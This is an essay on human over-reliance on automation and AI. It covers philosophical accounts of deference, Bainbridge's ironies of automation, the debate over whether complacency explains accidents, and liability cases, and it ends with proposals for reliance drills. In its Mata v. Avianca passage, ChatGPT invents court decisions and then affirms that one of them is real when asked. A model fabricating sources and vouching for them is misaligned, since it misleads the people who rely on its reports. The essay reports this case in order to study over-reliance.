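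If this is right, "adequate grounds" can be grounds for trusting the source rather than for believing a particular answer. Suppose the doctor follows a program because of its confident tone, while a colleague follows it because she has read the trial. Neither verifies individual diagnoses, but the colleague has checked in advance that the program is reliable for cases like those in the trial. A definition that required her to verify each diagnosis would count her as over-reliant even though she has good evidence for trusting the program.

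In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence a non-expert could use to decide which experts to trust: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. He gave particular weight to past records because an outsider can often confirm that a prediction came true even if she couldn't have made it.

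With machines, a trial can provide a past record, but arguments are less helpful because a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer and a novice may not spot the flaw. Goldman also pointed out that agreement adds little when the people who agree are not independent. Participants in the used-car experiment seem to have overlooked this when they treated two matching verdicts from one model as confirmation.

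Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. Part of the case for this is that a person who weighs the two can lose the benefit of the authority's better judgment. At the extreme, someone who overrules a better source whenever she disagrees with it ends up with the same answers she would have given alone. Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside can no longer use them to notice when the authority says something outrageous.

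Lackey's objection seems especially important for machines, which can fail in ways that would be obvious to a person. A program with an excellent record on adult X-rays may misread a child's growth plate as a fracture. A doctor who has stopped looking at the images won't notice the error, and the program's record on adults gives her no reason to trust it with children.

A machine's good record supports deferring to it only while the conditions behind that record last. The person who defers therefore needs some way of noticing when those conditions change, though she doesn't need to redo the machine's work. On the Royal Majesty, an occasional comparison with Loran-C would have been enough.

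### Finding out what someone's reasons were

The main practical objection to this definition is that researchers can't observe reasons. They can record which sources a person opened, but such a record can be misleading, as the students who looked at information without registering it show. Researchers can also ask people directly, but people may not know why they accepted an answer, and they may give a reason that sounds better than the real one.

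In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of using generative AI at work from 319 people, who reported how much critical thinking they had done. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. These are the workers' own impressions, and they don't show whether anyone thought too little, since someone with good reason to trust a tool should probably spend less effort checking it.

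Personal advice presents a further difficulty, because two people can accept the same recommendation for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* might seem to address this, but the reasons it varied were those of AI advisors, not of the people who consulted them. In the experiment, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. Three advisors answered each one. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, they gave this advice:

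| | Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose this kind of advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches her values in both** | Go to the party | Being there shows that she cares | 31% |
| **Matches only in the decision** | Go to the party | It will strengthen her reputation | 29% |
| **Matches only in the reason** | Stay home | The friendship will last better if she doesn't overextend herself | 40% |

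The percentages cover all eight dilemmas and show which advisor people would want to ask about a similar decision. The researchers suggest people may like hearing an alternative that appeals to their own values.

But people who ignored the reasons could have produced the same figures. Two of the three advisors always made the same recommendation, so participants who agreed with it had two advisors to choose from, and those who preferred the other option had only one. If 60% of choices followed the shared recommendation and were split evenly between its two advisors, the result would be 30%, 30% and 40%. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which decision each participant's values favored and did not ask what the participant would do, so some may have chosen the third advisor because they agreed with the recommendation. Participants showed no clear preference between the two advisors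 who made the same recommendation for different reasons.

The experiment does provide some evidence that people apply a stricter standard when they give a machine more control. Participants considered six new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They turned down all three advisors in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, and in 38% when it would act for them. This is evidence of caution, but it doesn't show good judgment, because the tasks had no right answers and participants didn't see what the advisors would do in them. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone checked the advice or reconsidered a decision because of it.

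To find out whether people's reliance depends on good reasons, an experimenter could first ask each participant to decide alone. Everyone would then get the same recommendation, but half would get reasons that don't support it. If both groups changed their minds equally often, the quality of the reasons evidently made no difference. Like the students' slower reading when the evidence contradicted the aid, this would show something about how people make choices without asking them to explain themselves. It would work better for groups than for individuals, because the same person can't see the advice for the first time under both conditions.

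## When people misuse automation, is the fault theirs?

A nurse who has 40 patients and no time to check a dose relies on her language model too much, but the hospital gave her 40 patients. Saying that she over-relied doesn't settle whose fault it was. The hospital's part falls under Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category, abuse, which means automating a task without due regard for how people will then perform. The nurse's misuse and the hospital's abuse can both contribute to the same unchecked dose.

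### The tasks nobody could automate

Fourteen years before Parasuraman and Riley's paper, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system by automating whatever they can. Operators are left with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They mostly have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

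Suppose a worker once controlled the temperature of a chemical process by hand, but has spent the last five years watching an automatic controller do it. When the controller fails, he overcorrects and the temperature swings. He can't easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsy control is causing the swings. Bainbridge points out that he needs more skill than usual then, because something has probably gone wrong with the process. He also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.

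Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

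If the computer does the job because it decides better than the operator, he also can't check its decisions by redoing them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong, because someone who makes more mistakes than a machine can still catch some of the machine's, as a doctor might with the misread growth plate. But she can do this only if she still looks at the images and remembers what a growth plate looks like.

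An operator can therefore over-rely on a machine without over-trusting it. Once he has lost the skill to replace it and the knowledge to question it, he may have no practical option but to go along with it. The same conditions can also lead to disuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with how much people value their skill, and with knowing that they could take over if necessary. If the operators were trying to stay in practice, it isn't obvious that they were wrong to switch.

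Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe how Boeing insisted that pilots who had flown earlier 737s needed no further training for the 737 MAX. The new aircraft contained software meant to smooth out its differences from the older ones, but neither the pilots nor the airlines knew it existed. The software pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. "Misuse" would be the wrong word for this, because pilots can't over-rely on a system they have never heard of, but "abuse" fits well.

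### Mismatched expectations and vicious cycles

Designers, managers and operators may each expect someone else to deal with a machine's failures. On the Royal Majesty, the expectations of the autopilot's maker, the cruise line and the officers were not absurd on their own, but together they meant that nobody checked the GPS against another source.

Managers may underestimate what operators still have to do, according to Lee and Seppelt in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, because automation often removes simple physical tasks and leaves mental ones that look easy. Organizations then put less emphasis on training for a job that has become harder. In one example, 75% of the questions on a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that the new equipment had made unnecessary. The equipment let an operator follow more ships at once, which made understanding the rules for avoiding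 collisions more important, but the exam gave them too little attention.

Staffing decisions can go wrong in a similar way. Automation makes the open ocean easier to cross, so a shipping company may cut the crew. The smaller crew then has to bring the ship into port, where there is more to do and the automation helps less. Lee and Seppelt treat this as a large-scale case of "clumsy automation", which makes easy work easier and hard work harder. Operators can make the problem worse themselves, because they are more willing to hand tasks to the machine when they have little to do than when they are busy.

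These problems can make one another worse. A machine works well for months, so its operator practices and checks less. When it fails, he notices late and responds badly. His managers conclude that people are unreliable and automate more of the job, which leaves him with even less practice. Work by Bainbridge and by Lee and Seppelt supports most of these steps, but it doesn't measure how often one failure leads to more automation, so the complete cycle is plausible but unproven.

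Disuse can also sustain itself. Lee and Seppelt report that trust often stays low after a period of failures, even when the machine works well again. An operator who has switched the machine off gets few chances to see that it has improved. If his managers then force him to use it, he may comply without getting a better idea of when to rely on it.

Bainbridge suggests having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't feasible. She adds that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Managers who bought a system to save on labor may be reluctant to follow this advice.

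Operators can still be at fault. One useful test is to ask how many people with the same training and equipment would have made the same mistake. In the Berlin group's 2012 experiment with the simulated space capsule, 18 of 42 trained students followed a wrong diagnosis. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation for an error that common. But the Royal Majesty's second officer did nothing after a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and probably far fewer officers would have done the same. The test has limits, since a whole crew can share a bad habit that each member should know to avoid.

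### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Investigators who look for the cause of an accident in the operator's mind often settle on complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model". They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence could show these models to be false, and that people easily stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

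Suppose a train driver passes a red signal, and an investigator blames complacency. If the only evidence of his complacency is that he passed the signal, the investigator has described the mistake again without explaining it. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) credits the psychologist John Flach with spotting similar circular reasoning about "situation awareness", roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Complacency is supposed to explain why someone lost situation awareness, but the loss is also the evidence that they were complacent.

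Dekker worries about the use of such terms outside research. He mentions a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. After an accident, anyone can find something important that the operator didn't know. Giving that gap a scientific name makes it sound like a discovery about the operator, when it may show only that the investigator knows the outcome.

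In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the charge that these were folk models. They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three, that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and self-reports, and that each is distinct from performance. They also rejected the claim that no evidence could count against the concepts.

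The reply works well for trust. Patton and Wickens found a weak correlation between trust and reliance, a result that could count against a theory in which trust determines reliance. If trust were just another name for reliance, the correlation could not have been weak.

But the three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues defend don't include complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example. Showing that trust can be measured doesn't show that complacency explains accidents.

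The Berlin experiments offer a better defense of the concept of complacency, because they recorded what people checked as well as what they missed. If complacency means checking too little, people who follow a wrong diagnosis should have skipped some of the necessary checks. Yet most of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed. The explanation could therefore be proved wrong, and for those students it was. Someone could still call them complacent for looking at the readings without taking them in. But if complacency can mean either not looking or looking without noticing, it is much harder to say what evidence would count against it, and Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint regains much of its force.

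Dekker goes too far in the other direction when he writes that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "nonsense". Their comparison with an ideal monitor makes a charge of complacency harder to prove, but it also gives the word a clear meaning.

Proving that an operator was complacent doesn't explain why they checked too little. In the 1993 experiment with the four gauges, the experimenters made people more watchful just by varying the machine's reliability, so having little reason to look explains the lack of checking better than complacency does.

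Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to states of mind that researchers can only infer, and more to how people perform. Accident investigators could follow this advice by reporting that the officers did not compare the GPS with Loran-C, then listing what made that comparison unlikely. Beliefs still matter, though, because the remedy can depend on them. A pharmacist who thinks her program catches everything needs better information about it, but if she knows its faults and is too tired to check, she needs a shorter shift.

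### Drivers and lawyers

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a human driver sat behind the wheel. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, cite two findings about the crash. The car's software had not been built to consider jaywalkers, and police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the driver had relied less on the automation and watched the road. The findings are compatible, but someone who hears only one of them will blame the company for the first or the driver for the second.

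US regulators put more weight on design when they investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update, though it disagreed with the regulators' analysis. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation the following April, it concluded that Autopilot let drivers do so little that its checks on their attention were too weak. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and it opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

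"Foreseeable" matters here because a manufacturer that can predict that many drivers will stop watching the road has a reason to design for that. The drivers still misused the system, but the same finding can also describe something close to abuse by the manufacturer.

Courts have been stricter with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them said he had not realized it could make up cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had said yes. Like the Royal Majesty's hourly chart, this check used the source that was already wrong. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also criticized them for standing by the cases after others questioned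 them, which was a separate fault from relying on ChatGPT.

In June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, England's High Court called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against false citations, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. This gives managers some responsibility without excusing the lawyer who signed the document.

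It makes sense to hold these lawyers to a stricter standard than the drivers. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and has days to do it, whereas a driver may have seconds to react after hours of watching a car drive itself. But an authority's verdict on whose fault something was may also depend partly on whom it can order to change. A judge can fine a lawyer for filing a false brief, but the company that made the chatbot isn't a party to the case. The road safety agency can press a manufacturer to recall its cars, but it doesn't discipline drivers.

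### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the responsibility for overreliance on the companies that supply AI. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose among job applicants. A provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Hunter and colleagues, quoting a 2021 draft, describe the article as requiring providers to design such systems with an awareness of people's tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", but the awareness it requires is that of the people overseeing the system.

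These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The duty will probably change little if providers meet it with a warning alone. Many of the Berlin students followed the wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check every one. People can know that they tend to over-rely on machines and still do it, especially when they are busy. The power to disregard a system's output is also of little use to an employee whose manager gives her 30 seconds per application.

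### Planned mistakes

Hunter and colleagues propose that organizations test for overreliance with "reliance drills." An organization secretly puts mistakes into the AI advice its staff receive and checks whether they reject it. Many companies already run a similar test by sending employees fake scam emails.

A hospital might run drills on doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients. The model would put a small but important medical error in about one draft in a thousand, and the system would block those emails from being sent. A doctor who tried to send one would learn of the mistake and count as "potentially over-reliant". If she did this repeatedly, the hospital could send her on a course. If many doctors failed, it could change how they review emails or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI. Hunter and colleagues would restrict drills to a separate training environment if a planted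 mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

They suggest testing the idea on at least 150 medical students but report no results. The best evidence therefore comes from the Berlin group, whose students rarely followed a wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail early on. That is encouraging because a drill also lets people experience a failure instead of just hearing that one could occur. But the group also found that experiencing missed alarms did not make people more careful about wrong diagnoses, so doctors who have learned to look for wrong doses may still overlook a missing warning about side effects.

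Bainbridge objected to a version of this idea in 1983. She thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Hunter and colleagues recognize that staff may overcorrect, and recommend talking to them after each drill about what the AI does well. One planted error in a thousand emails probably wouldn't damage trust much, but it also wouldn't reveal much about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would see a planted error about once every 50 working days. If 200 doctors each catch 90% of such errors, about 20 of them will fail their first drill, although they are no less careful than the rest.

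A failed drill also doesn't quite show what Hunter and colleagues mean by overreliance, which is following an AI's advice on a problem one would solve better alone. In their example, a model wrongly tells a medical student that a certain heart sound indicates aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A student who would have given the same wrong answer on her own fails the drill, but the AI has not made her any worse. To tell whether it has, the organization would need to know how she does without it.

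Drills could be more informative about the workplace than about the people in it. A hospital could randomly give half of its doctors more time to review their emails, then compare how many planted errors each half caught. If the doctors with more time caught many more, the hospital would have good reason to change its schedule before sending anyone for training.
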